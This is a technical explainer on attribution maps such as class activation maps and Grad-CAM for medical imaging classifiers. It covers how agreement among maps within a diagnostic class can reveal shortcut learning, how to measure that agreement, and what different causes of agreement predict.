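# Similar attribution maps within a class, and what they reveal about shortcuts in medical imaging datasets

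## What attribution maps and shortcuts are

An attribution map is a heatmap over one image that estimates how much each region contributed to a model's output. Medical imaging researchers use these maps to check what a diagnostic model bases its answers on, usually one patient at a time. Some also compare maps across many patients. If everyone with the same diagnosis gets a similar map, the model is relying on something those images share, which may be the disease or the way the images were made.

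Suppose a classifier sorts lung ultrasound images into patients with and without COVID-19, and its attribution maps highlight the same horizontal strip near the top of the image in every patient with the disease. A clinician might find this reassuring, because the pleura, the membrane around the lung, appears there as a bright line, and an irregular pleural line is a known sign of COVID-19, but a model that told the patients apart by machine settings could produce the same maps. The strip's appearance also changes with the probe, the gain (how strongly the machine amplifies the echoes) and the depth setting, which moves the pleura up or down the picture.

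Published maps come fairly close to this case, though they are less uniform than the imagined ones. *COVID-Net USPro*, which describes a COVID-19 screening model for ultrasound, shows two maps of positive patients, and both mark the pleura at the top. Only one also marks the bottom of the image, where bright streaks running down from the pleura (B-lines) and the dark areas between them indicate abnormal lung. The team, which had an emergency physician review a random set of images, considered the map that marks both areas closer to the disease. *A Review of Deep Learning Applications in Lung Ultrasound Imaging* describes another classifier, Mini-COVIDNet, whose maps tended to mark irregular pleural lines with B-lines in COVID-19 and consolidated tissue in pneumonia, though not in all cases.

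### From an image to a class score

The classifier receives an image as a grid of brightness values. The best-known mapping methods were developed for convolutional neural networks, which process that grid in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input grid. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern appears. The new grid is usually coarser than the last. Early filters respond to edges and specks, and later ones respond to larger arrangements, such as a bright line with streaks below it.

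In the simplest design, the network then averages each final feature map over all positions, a step called global average pooling. This leaves one number per channel, which measures how strongly that channel's pattern is present in the image as a whole. To compute the score for a class, the network multiplies each number by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products. Finally, the softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one.

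A training algorithm sets the filters and the weights by adjusting them gradually until the scores match the labels of the training images. Each label gives the diagnosis for a whole image but doesn't show where the evidence is, so any pattern that helps separate the classes can end up with a large weight.

### Class activation maps

Averaging throws away location, but a little algebra gets it back, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed. Write A_k(i,j) for the value of channel k at row i and column j, w_k,c for the weight of channel k in class c, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

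S_c = Σ_k w_k,c · (1/Z) Σ_i,j A_k(i,j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_i,j [ Σ_k w_k,c · A_k(i,j) ]

The part in square brackets has one value for each cell. It is the class activation map:

M_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_k,c · A_k(i,j)

The class score is therefore the average of the map, and each cell's value shows how much that cell raised or lowered the score.

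A grid of four cells is enough to show this. Suppose channel 1 responds to bright streaks and has a weight of 1 for the class "disease", while channel 2 responds to smooth grey texture and has a weight of −0.5.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The map values add up to 2 and average 0.5. Pooling first gives channel averages of 1.5 and 2, which lead to the same result, 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The map values are highest at the top left because the streaks are there.

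An image has a separate map for each class. In one photograph that Zhou and colleagues used, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. Comparing maps between patients makes sense only if the maps are for the same class.

### Grad-CAM and two other methods

The derivation above works only if the network ends in average pooling followed by a single layer of weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by using gradients in place of the class weights. A gradient here is the amount by which the class score y_c would change if one value in a feature map rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each channel to get the channel's weight, and then combines the channels as before:

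α_k,c = (1/Z) Σ_i,j ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

L_c(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k,c · A_k(i,j))

The max operation, known as a ReLU, sets negative cells to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the class. In the four-cell example, raising any one cell of channel 1 by one unit raises that channel's average by 0.25 and the score by 0.25, so the channel's Grad-CAM weight is 0.25. The same calculation gives channel 2 a weight of −0.125. The resulting map is 1, 0.25, 0, 0, which is the class activation map divided by four, with its negative cells set to zero. In networks with more complicated final layers, the gradients differ from cell to cell and from image to image, so their average is an approximation and the cells no longer add up to the score.

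*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, the method divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and keeps the total constant down to the pixels. Pixels end up with positive values if they support the class and negative values if they count against it.

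Input gradients are the oldest of the four. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass and displayed its absolute value. The map shows where a small change to a pixel would move the score most, which differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score.

All four kinds of map are estimates, and they can misreport what a model uses.

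### What happens before anyone sees the map

Class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps have the resolution of the last feature maps, often 7×7 or 14×14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7×7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. In lung ultrasound, a block that size could include the pleural line and much of what lies above and below it. When Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, to enlarge its grid from 7×7 to 14×14, its error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although it classified slightly worse.

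Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation. The resulting colour map is smooth and looks far more precise than the 49 numbers it is based on.

Most pipelines also rescale each map separately. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*: remove the negative values, subtract the map's minimum, divide by its range, and resize. Every map then runs from 0 to 1, whatever its original values. The patient from the worked example appears below as patient A, alongside two others.

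| Patient | Map values | Class score | Map after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, −1, −2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.05 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.4, 0.1, −3, −2 | −1.125 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0 |

The three displayed maps are identical, even though the evidence in patient B is a tenth as strong as in patient A, and in patient C the evidence against the disease outweighs the evidence for it. Rescaling is harmless for finding the hottest spot in one image, but it matters a great deal when averaging the maps of a whole class into a group-level map, because a patient with almost no evidence then counts as much as a patient with plenty. Rescaling can also inflate within-class agreement, the similarity between maps of different patients with the same label.

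### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not evidence of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that depends on such a feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

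Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training images equally well, so testing on the same layout could not have shown which of the three the network used.

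Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and much of its accuracy came from combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

The hospital in that case is an acquisition variable, a fact about how an image was made. Others are the device, the probe position, the gain, the depth and the cropping. Shortcuts can also have other origins, such as treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists both the patient's position in COVID-19 detection, which is an acquisition variable, and chest drains in images of collapsed lungs, which are there because a doctor has already found and treated the problem. Some shortcuts may not be visible to a person. *Localising Shortcut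 Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks can classify sex from brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot name the features that would let them do so reliably. A radiologist may look at a region highlighted in an attribution map and still not know what in it affected the model's score.

### How an acquisition variable becomes tied to a label

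Very sick patients are hard to move, so staff often scan them in bed with a portable machine, while healthier patients walk to the imaging department. Illness then affects the image along two routes:

- illness → changes in the lung → image
- illness → scan at the bedside → portable machine, different probe position, gain and depth → image

The model is trained only on images and their labels, and neither indicates that the first route is the one doctors care about. The made-up numbers below show how well the second route can work.

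| | Scanned at the bedside | Scanned in the department |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 45 | 5 |
| Without the disease | 5 | 45 |

A rule that labels every bedside image as diseased is right for 90 of these 100 patients, even though it ignores any signs of disease in the image. Researchers usually report performance as the AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The bedside rule scores the sick patient higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, so its AUC is 0.90, which many teams would consider a good result.

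At a hospital that scans everyone at the bedside, the rule gives every patient the same score and its AUC drops to 0.5. This is an external test, an evaluation on images from a source that supplied no training data. It exposes the rule because the new hospital uses bedside scans differently. At a hospital that used them as the first one did, the AUC would again have been 0.90.

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends partly on how easy the shortcut is to detect. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes a hypothetical dataset from two scanner manufacturers whose images differ plainly, for instance in average brightness. If the manufacturer correlates with the diagnosis and is far easier to detect than the disease, the model learns to identify the manufacturer, and its results on the training set could be perfect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning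 via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared models at several levels of correlation between the label and a second variable, and found that reliance on the shortcut also depended on that level.

Some evidence from breast ultrasound suggests that the area around a lesion can indicate the label. *Beyond Classification* (2026) reports an experiment that fed an encoder the original images from the BUSI dataset, then the lesions alone, then the backgrounds alone. The silhouette score, which is near 1 when the classes form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap, was 0.751 for the originals, 0.631 for the backgrounds and 0.250 for the lesions. Cutting out a lesion can leave a hole with the lesion's outline, which is real diagnostic information, but it is still concerning that the backgrounds separated the classes better than the lesions did.

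### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a variable if someone can read that variable from the model's internal features. It relies on the variable if changing the variable changes the prediction. If the four-cell example had a third channel that responded to the grain in images from a portable machine, the model would encode the use of that machine. If the channel's weight for "disease" were zero, it would add nothing to the score or the class activation map, so the model would not rely on that information. If the weight were large, the model would use the information as a shortcut.

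Researchers usually check for encoding with a probe. They freeze the trained network and replace its final layer with one trained to predict the acquisition variable from the same features. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes this for a network that classifies fetal ultrasound images into four standard views. Although nobody had trained the network's features to identify the scanner, a probe did so with an AUC of 0.914. Another probe identified the hospital with an AUC of 0.770.

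To test whether the view classifier used the scanner information, the researchers in the same study then compared the weights that pick out a view with the weights that pick out a scanner. The two sets of weights were nearly unrelated, but they became more alike when the researchers rebuilt the training set so that most images of each view came from a single scanner. This is good evidence that the method can detect a strong shortcut, but weaker evidence that the original model was free of one, since the weights that best identify a scanner need not point in the direction in which the features move when the scanner changes. The researchers inferred reliance from the weights and did not test whether changing the scanner behind an image changed the prediction.

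In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) intervened more directly by strengthening or weakening the information about patient age in the features of a chest X-ray model for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They trained many versions, some on data in which age and effusion were correlated and others on data balanced for age, and measured how unevenly each performed across ages. The amount of age information in a version's features was nearly useless for telling whether age was distorting its predictions. Among versions that encoded age about equally well (probes that predicted age from the features were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years), performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life after training on the correlated data and 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

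Not all tools distinguish encoding from reliance. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that treats a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features among patients with the same diagnosis. This is encoding by the definitions above, and given the results of Brown and colleagues, it is best read as a reason to test for reliance.

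## How to measure whether maps in a class agree

To measure within-class agreement, researchers choose images, align them, normalise the attribution maps, summarise the maps and compare the result with a baseline. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a class look more or less uniform than it is.

### Choosing the images

Agreement within a class should be measured between maps from different patients. An ultrasound examination produces a video, and neighbouring frames show almost the same tissue with the same probe and settings, so their maps look alike whatever the model has learned. Suppose a class has three patients with 100 frames each. Of the 44,850 possible pairs of frames, 14,850 come from a single patient. If maps of the same patient correlate at 0.95 and maps of different patients at 0.2, the average over all pairs is 0.45, more than twice the correlation between patients.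 Using one frame per patient or leaving out pairs from the same patient avoids this. The margin of error should also be based on the number of patients rather than the number of frames.

Repeated scans cause the same problem in MRI. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease on 969 brain scans of 344 people, each scanned on up to three dates. They split the data into training and test sets by person, not by scan, so the test maps came from brains new to the network. They also mapped the Alzheimer's score for both patients and healthy people, which made the two groups' maps comparable.

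Maps can also agree because the images share a source. In *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning*, Visuña, Yang and colleagues (2022) combined 11,954 images from two public databases, taking the healthy and tuberculosis images from one and the COVID-19 and viral pneumonia images from the other. They reached 99% accuracy and used Grad-CAM to check that the networks relied on the lungs. However, if the COVID-19 maps in such a dataset agree with each other and differ from the healthy maps, either the disease or the database could be the reason. It is safer to take both classes from every source and measure agreement within each source.

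### Aligning the images

Comparing maps cell by cell makes sense only if a given cell shows the same anatomy in every patient. In brain MRI, registration software makes this roughly true by warping each scan to match a standard brain. Böhle and colleagues did this at a resolution of 1 mm, and Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) did the same with scans from the same collection in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. Registration works well for these scans because they cover the whole head and nearly all brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. After registration, researchers can use an atlas to look up which brain region each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to.

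Chest X-rays can be aligned only approximately. Software can shift and stretch the images until the outlines of the lungs match, but an X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, so structures at different depths move relative to each other if the patient turns slightly. A shallow breath also changes the shape of the lungs. The alignment is probably good enough for comparing the upper left lung between patients, but not for comparing single pixels.

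Ultrasound images are much harder to align. The operator chooses the probe's position and angle, and the image shows only a thin slice of the tissue below. The type of probe determines whether the image is rectangular or fan-shaped. In lung ultrasound, software could bring the pleural line to the same height in every image and correct for depth, but images usually have no landmark that fixes the sideways position. Maps can therefore be compared by how far below the pleura the heat lies, but hardly by where along the pleura it lies. Alignment also moves anything attached to the image frame, such as text in a corner, so agreement is worth measuring before alignment too.

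*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) avoids comparing maps of different images because it uses photographs, where objects vary in position, size and rotation. Two maps can then be far apart even though the model used the same feature in both images. They can also be close together when the model used different features that happened to be in the same place. Aligning the images well solves only the first problem.

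### Normalising the maps

Raw values keep the differences in evidence that rescaling hides, but only if they are on a common scale. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) average maps directly when the mapping method satisfies completeness, which means that the values in a map add up to the model's confidence in its answer. For other methods, they normalise within each image or across the dataset, or use only the ranking of the pixels.

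Another option is to divide each map by its sum. Each map then shows the share of total attribution in each cell, and patients with strong and weak evidence count equally. The choice affects an average map but not a Pearson correlation, because multiplying a map by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Setting negative values to zero can change both.

Smoothing the maps usually increases agreement, because it lets nearby hot spots overlap. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, a 2022 study, compared heatmaps with a map of brain changes compiled from 77 earlier studies. For each mapping method, it used the amount of smoothing that gave the best overlap, which ranged from 4 to 8 mm for the three network methods. This may be reasonable when the aim is to find the best match, but the smoothing for a baseline then needs to be chosen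 in the same way.

### Summarising the maps

Write M_p(i,j) for the map of patient p and n for the number of patients in the class. The mean map is the average in each cell, and the variance map shows how much the patients differ there:

M̄(i,j) = (1/n) Σ_p M_p(i,j)

V(i,j) = (1/n) Σ_p [M_p(i,j) − M̄(i,j)]²

A mean map is easy to read but blurs any feature whose position varies between images. Suppose a hospital prints a text marker in a random corner of each image, and the model relies only on that marker. On a grid of four cells, each patient's map has a 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. For a large class, the mean map is about 0.25 everywhere, the same as for a model that used the whole image evenly. The variance map distinguishes the two models, with about 0.19 in every cell for the one that relies on the marker and 0 for the one that uses the image evenly. But it doesn't show that the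 attribution always falls on a marker, because a lesion whose position varied in the same way would give the same mean and variance maps.

A peak-density map shows how often each position is the hottest cell in a patient's attribution map. Researchers have drawn such plots for lung ultrasound. The plots don't depend on the scale of the heat values, but they record only one location for a patient with disease in two places, and a tiny change in heat can move the peak across the image.

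The mean pairwise correlation compares whole maps. For two maps A and B with averages Ā and B̄, the Pearson correlation is

r(A,B) = Σ (A_i − Ā)(B_i − B̄) / √[ Σ (A_i − Ā)² · Σ (B_i − B̄)² ]

where i runs over all cells. *Challenging the Black Box*, a 2024 comparison of maps made by different methods, reads 1 as the highest consistency, 0 as random noise and −1 as an inverted map. To measure agreement within a class, researchers can average r over all pairs of different patients.

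This average also fails to detect the moving marker, even though the model uses it in every patient. Two maps correlate at 1 if the marker is in the same corner and at −1/3 if it is in different corners. If the corners are random, a quarter of pairs match, so the average is ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0.

Empty background can also raise the correlation. The two-cell maps (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) correlate at −1. If both images also contain two cells of black border with no heat, the correlation rises to 0.33, although the tissue is unchanged. Ultrasound images often have a lot of black around the scanned area, so it makes sense to calculate the correlation only inside that area.

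Overlap measures compare only the hottest part of each map. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that is hot in both maps by the area that is hot in at least one. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the hottest 5%, 15% and 25% of each map to measure consistency. For two randomly scattered sets of pixels that each cover a share f of the image, the expected IoU is about f/(2 − f), or 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14 respectively. An IoU of 0.14 would therefore be well above chance at 5% but not at 25%. Overlap ignores differences within the hot area and the distance between hot pixels that don't coincide. If the heat follows a thin pleural line, a shift of a few pixels can reduce the overlap to almost nothing.

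Ranking larger areas instead of single pixels reduces the effect of small misalignments. Researchers add up the heat in each cell of a coarse grid, or in each region of an atlas, and rank the cells or regions from hottest to coldest. They then compare two patients with the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Ranking discards the size of the differences, and the order of the coldest cells may be mostly noise. Regions of unequal size also need a correction. Böhle and colleagues found that a brain region's summed heat depended strongly on its volume, so they also divided the sum by the number of voxels.

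### Comparing classes

Maps that agree closely within a class may also agree with maps from other classes. In the invented example below, A and B are maps for two patients with a disease, and D is the map for a healthy person. All three maps show evidence for the disease, and the values in each add up to 1.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (disease) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
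| B (disease) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D (healthy) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average of each map is 0.25. Subtracting it from A leaves 0.35, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.15, and subtracting it from B leaves 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The products of these differences add up to 0.13, and their squares add up to 0.17 for A and 0.11 for B. The correlation is therefore 0.13 / √(0.17 × 0.11) = 0.95. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the first row of this table:

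| Measure | A and B | A and D | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| IoU of the hottest cell | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Patient A's map correlates more strongly with the healthy person's map than with the other patient's, even though the correlation between the two patients is 0.95. On average, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 within the disease class and 0.94 between the classes, so it barely separates them. The Spearman correlation does separate them, but only because D has slightly more heat at the bottom left. Since the measures can lead to different conclusions, researchers should choose one before they look at the results.

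With more patients, researchers can test whether maps agree more within a class than between classes. They randomly reassign the diagnoses to the finished maps many times and recalculate the difference in agreement each time. If the real difference is no larger than most of the recalculated ones, there is little evidence that the class has a pattern of its own.

Rieke and colleagues found something similar to the invented example in their Alzheimer's study. They averaged the maps of patients and of healthy people and calculated what share of the heat fell in each brain region. The results for two of their methods were as follows.

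| Region and method | Alzheimer's | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal, input gradients | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Inferior temporal, input gradients | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Fusiform, input gradients | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Middle temporal, occlusion | 12.1% | 6.2% |

The gradient maps are practically the same in both groups. Rieke and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a network has to use the same regions to detect that a disease is present or absent. The maps also cannot show which diagnosis the evidence favours, because they show only the absolute size of a change in probability. The two probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Occlusion, which covers part of the scan and records how the prediction changes, produced a larger difference between the groups, although Rieke and colleagues suspected that the network may have treated the covered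 patch as shrunken brain tissue.

Böhle and colleagues used scans from the same collection but mapped them with layer-wise relevance propagation. They found very little heat for Alzheimer's in healthy people, partly because the method distributes the Alzheimer's score over the image, so a low score produces little heat. Dividing each map by its sum would remove this difference in total heat. They also found that the maps varied a lot between patients. Low agreement within a class is not necessarily a fault, because a disease can affect different places in different people.

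### Untrained, shuffled and retrained models

Comparing classes doesn't show how much agreement comes from the images and the mapping method. To measure this, researchers can produce maps of the same patients with an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Any agreement between these maps must come from something other than learning, such as the common layout of the images or the coarse grid. This baseline could be high for some methods. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, describes work on measuring fetal heads in ultrasound in which two methods produced maps that were insensitive to the model.

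A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter baseline. Researchers randomly reassign the diagnoses among the training images before training. The network can still develop filters for edges and textures, and it may memorise individual images, but it has no consistent link between image and diagnosis to learn. If its maps agree as much as those of the network trained on the original labels, the agreement is not evidence that the original network found such a link. Shuffling the diagnoses only within each hospital would preserve any difference in disease rates between hospitals, so a network could still learn to recognise the hospital. Its maps would then show how much agreement that shortcut can produce.

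It also helps to train the real model twice and compare each patient's two maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) did this using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. XRAI, a method that assigns heat to whole regions, scored 0.836. SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.270. If a patient's own map changes that much after retraining, low agreement between different patients' maps is weak evidence that the patients themselves differ.

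### Published consistency metrics

Fel and colleagues based two scores on this kind of comparison. They divided a dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For every image, they compared the map from the network not trained on that image with the maps from the other four. They defined the distance δ between two maps as 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation, so a map has a distance of 0 from both an identical map and its exact inverse.

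They sorted the distances into two sets. S₌ contains those where both networks classified the image correctly, and S≠ contains those where only one did. Mean generalisability, or MeGe, is high when the distances in S₌ are small on average:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average of δ in S₌)

Relative consistency, or ReCo, measures how well a threshold γ separates the two sets:

ReCo = max over γ of [ P(γ) + N(γ) − 1 ]

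Here P(γ) is the share of distances up to γ that belong to S₌, and N(γ) is the share of distances above γ that belong to S≠. Suppose S₌ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and S≠ contains 0.3 and 0.6. The mean of S₌ is 0.233, so MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.233) = 0.81. The best threshold is 0.4, where P is 3/4 and N is 1, so ReCo is 3/4 + 1 − 1 = 0.75.

Both scores fell when Fel and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights or trained them on wrong labels. The scores also depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, SmoothGrad had a ReCo of 0.15 with a standard network and 0.90 with one designed so that its output could not change faster than its input. The two networks had similar accuracy, so a difference in map consistency need not reflect a difference in accuracy.

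Neither score measures within-class agreement, because both use only distances between maps of the same image. ReCo could be adapted to aligned medical images by using S₌ for distances between maps from patients with the same diagnosis and S≠ for distances between maps from patients with different diagnoses.

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, do compare maps of different images. A separately trained network converts each map into a list of features, z. For each class k, they calculate the average distance between its maps and the class centre μ_k, and divide this by the distances between class centres:

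IIES = (1/K) Σ_k { [ (1/M) Σ_i d(z_i,k , μ_k) ] / [ (1/K) Σ_j≠k d(μ_j , μ_k) ] }

K is the number of classes and M the number of maps in each. A lower value means that the maps are similar within classes and different between them. On chest X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the score was 3.89 for an ordinary network. With two classes, that means the average map was almost twice as far from the centre of its own class as the two centres were from each other. Stammer and colleagues then trained the network together with a second one that predicted the label from the maps alone. The score dropped to 0.75, and the accuracy of a simple linear classifier at predicting the label from the maps rose from 74.87% to 99.92%.

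The network's own diagnostic accuracy rose only from 60.86% to 63.41%, even though its maps had become almost perfectly distinctive. Training can evidently produce agreement within a class directly, so a good score on a metric of that agreement is weak evidence that a model has learned the disease.

### Averaging by part instead of position

All the measures that compare positions struggle with a marker that moves. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, address this with Segment Attribution Tables, which average heat by named part. A segmentation model first outlines the parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "watermark". The average heat in part s is

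ā_s = (1/Z_s) Σ_x,y M_s(x,y) · A(x,y)

where A is the attribution map, M_s is 1 inside the part and 0 outside, and Z_s is the number of pixels in the part. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of this average and rank the parts within each image. In the example with the marker in a random corner, "marker" would come first for every patient.

To summarise many images, researchers average each part's heat or rank, either over only the images that contain the part or over all images, counting it as zero where it is missing. Averaging over all images makes a rare shortcut look unimportant, while averaging over only the images that contain it can rank it highly based on very few cases.

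They tested the tables on networks that told horses from zebras, after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra photographs. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra training images had one, but accuracy on test images with and without watermarks stayed close until the share passed 25%. The gap in accuracy then grew from 3.6% to 50%, while the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, so the rank alone would not have shown how much the shortcut could affect accuracy.

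In another experiment, they used photographs of actions that usually appear in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a more varied set, then made a table for each network for three of the actions. The person was the most important part in only one of the six tables. The network trained on the more varied set gave more heat to the person in all three actions, and generally less to parts such as rock and water.

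The tables build on the work of Pfau and colleagues, who measured heat only on the ink that doctors use to mark skin lesions. Hinns and Martens argue that such a number is hard to interpret without other parts or other models to compare it with. Their method depends on finding the right parts. In the watermark experiment, they put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts themselves. A table for lung ultrasound would need reliable outlines of the pleural line, B-lines, ribs and any text on the screen, and a shortcut that nobody thought to outline could go unnoticed.

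Some shortcuts don't occupy a separate region of the image. Stammer and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour during training. A map that highlights the digit cannot show whether the network used the digit's shape or colour. The gain setting in ultrasound poses the same problem because it changes the brightness of the whole image, including the pleural line.

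## Why maps in a class agree, and what each cause predicts

Attribution maps of patients with the same diagnosis can agree for at least five reasons: the disease has a typical site, all patients share the same basic anatomy, an acquisition variable is tied to the label, the mapping method itself produces similar maps, or the dataset contains repeated patients or near-duplicate images. Several of these causes can occur together in one dataset, and a measure of within-class agreement cannot separate them. However, they lead to different expectations about the maps of the other class, the maps from another hospital, and the model's accuracy after masking (covering the region that the maps highlight).

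### Five causes of agreement

The predictions below assume that every map, including maps for healthy people, shows evidence for the disease and not just the size of an effect.

If a disease usually affects one part of an organ, the attribution maps of a model that detects the damage will highlight that part in most patients with the disease. Maps for healthy people should show little heat there. At another hospital, the maps should highlight the same anatomy, even if a different machine places it elsewhere in the image. Masking that part of the organ should lower accuracy at both hospitals, because it removes real evidence of the disease.

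Attribution maps can also highlight anatomy that every patient has. Orzeł-Łomozik, Łomozik and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, trained networks to distinguish four standard ultrasound views of the heart. In their examples of clear images, most of the Grad-CAM heat fell on structures in the middle of the heart. All four views show heart tissue there, so such maps are likely to agree within classes, between classes, and across hospitals that scan the same views. The effect of masking this anatomy depends on whether it looks different in each class, as it did here. A simulated shadow across a tenth of the image's width reduced accuracy from about 85% to 72–74%, and the widest shadow reduced it to about 65% for one network. Covering an edge that looks the same in everyone would probably have made little difference.

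If an acquisition variable causes the agreement, the pattern in the maps depends on the kind of variable. A marker that appears only in images of one class produces heat at the marker in that class's maps and no heat there in the other's. A setting such as depth has some value in every image, so the maps of both classes may highlight the same region. At another hospital, maps within a class should agree less or highlight a different region, unless staff there have the same habits. Masking the highlighted region should lower accuracy at the first hospital but have little effect, or even raise accuracy, where the variable no longer matches the diagnosis.

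Such a variable can make a large difference. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a cancer model trained on mammograms from two sources. Its AUC was 0.367 higher on exams that fit the link between source and cancer than on exams that went against it. When the researchers drew cancers and non-cancers equally from both sources for training, the gap shrank to 0.092.

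The mapping method alone can make maps agree, for instance by highlighting strong edges in any image. If it does, the same pattern should appear in the other class and in images from other hospitals, and masking the highlighted region should reduce accuracy no more than masking another region of the same size.

Repeated patients and near-duplicates make maps agree because the images are almost the same. The lung ultrasound data in *COVID-Net L2C-ULTRA*, for example, consist of 16,649 images from 147 patients, or about 113 per patient. This agreement should disappear when researchers use one image per patient, and it should not recur in new patients at another hospital. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found duplicate images in PadChest, a collection of 160,861 chest X-rays. Sampling by patient number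 would miss any copy filed under a different patient's number.

| Cause of agreement | Maps of the other class | Maps at another hospital | Accuracy when the region is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease with a typical site | Little heat at that site | Heat on the same anatomy | Falls at both hospitals |
| Anatomy that every patient shares | Heat on the same structure | Heat on the same structure if the view is the same | Falls only if the structure looks different in each class |
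| Acquisition variable tied to the label | No heat there for a marker found in one class; possibly the same region for a setting | Agreement weakens or moves, unless scanning habits are the same | Falls at the first hospital; changes little or rises where the link is absent |
| Mapping method | The same pattern | The same pattern | Falls no more than after masking another region of the same size |
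| Repeated patients or near-duplicates | No shared pattern, though the class may have repeats of its own | Agreement disappears with one image per new patient | No particular change |

Maps of the other class don't help much in telling a disease from a marker, because they should show little heat in either case. Maps from another hospital with different scanning habits are more useful. The causes can also overlap. In lung ultrasound, the pleura is both the disease site and anatomy that every lung shares, so a group-level map of COVID-19 patients may highlight it for both reasons.

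### Acquisition variables in ultrasound

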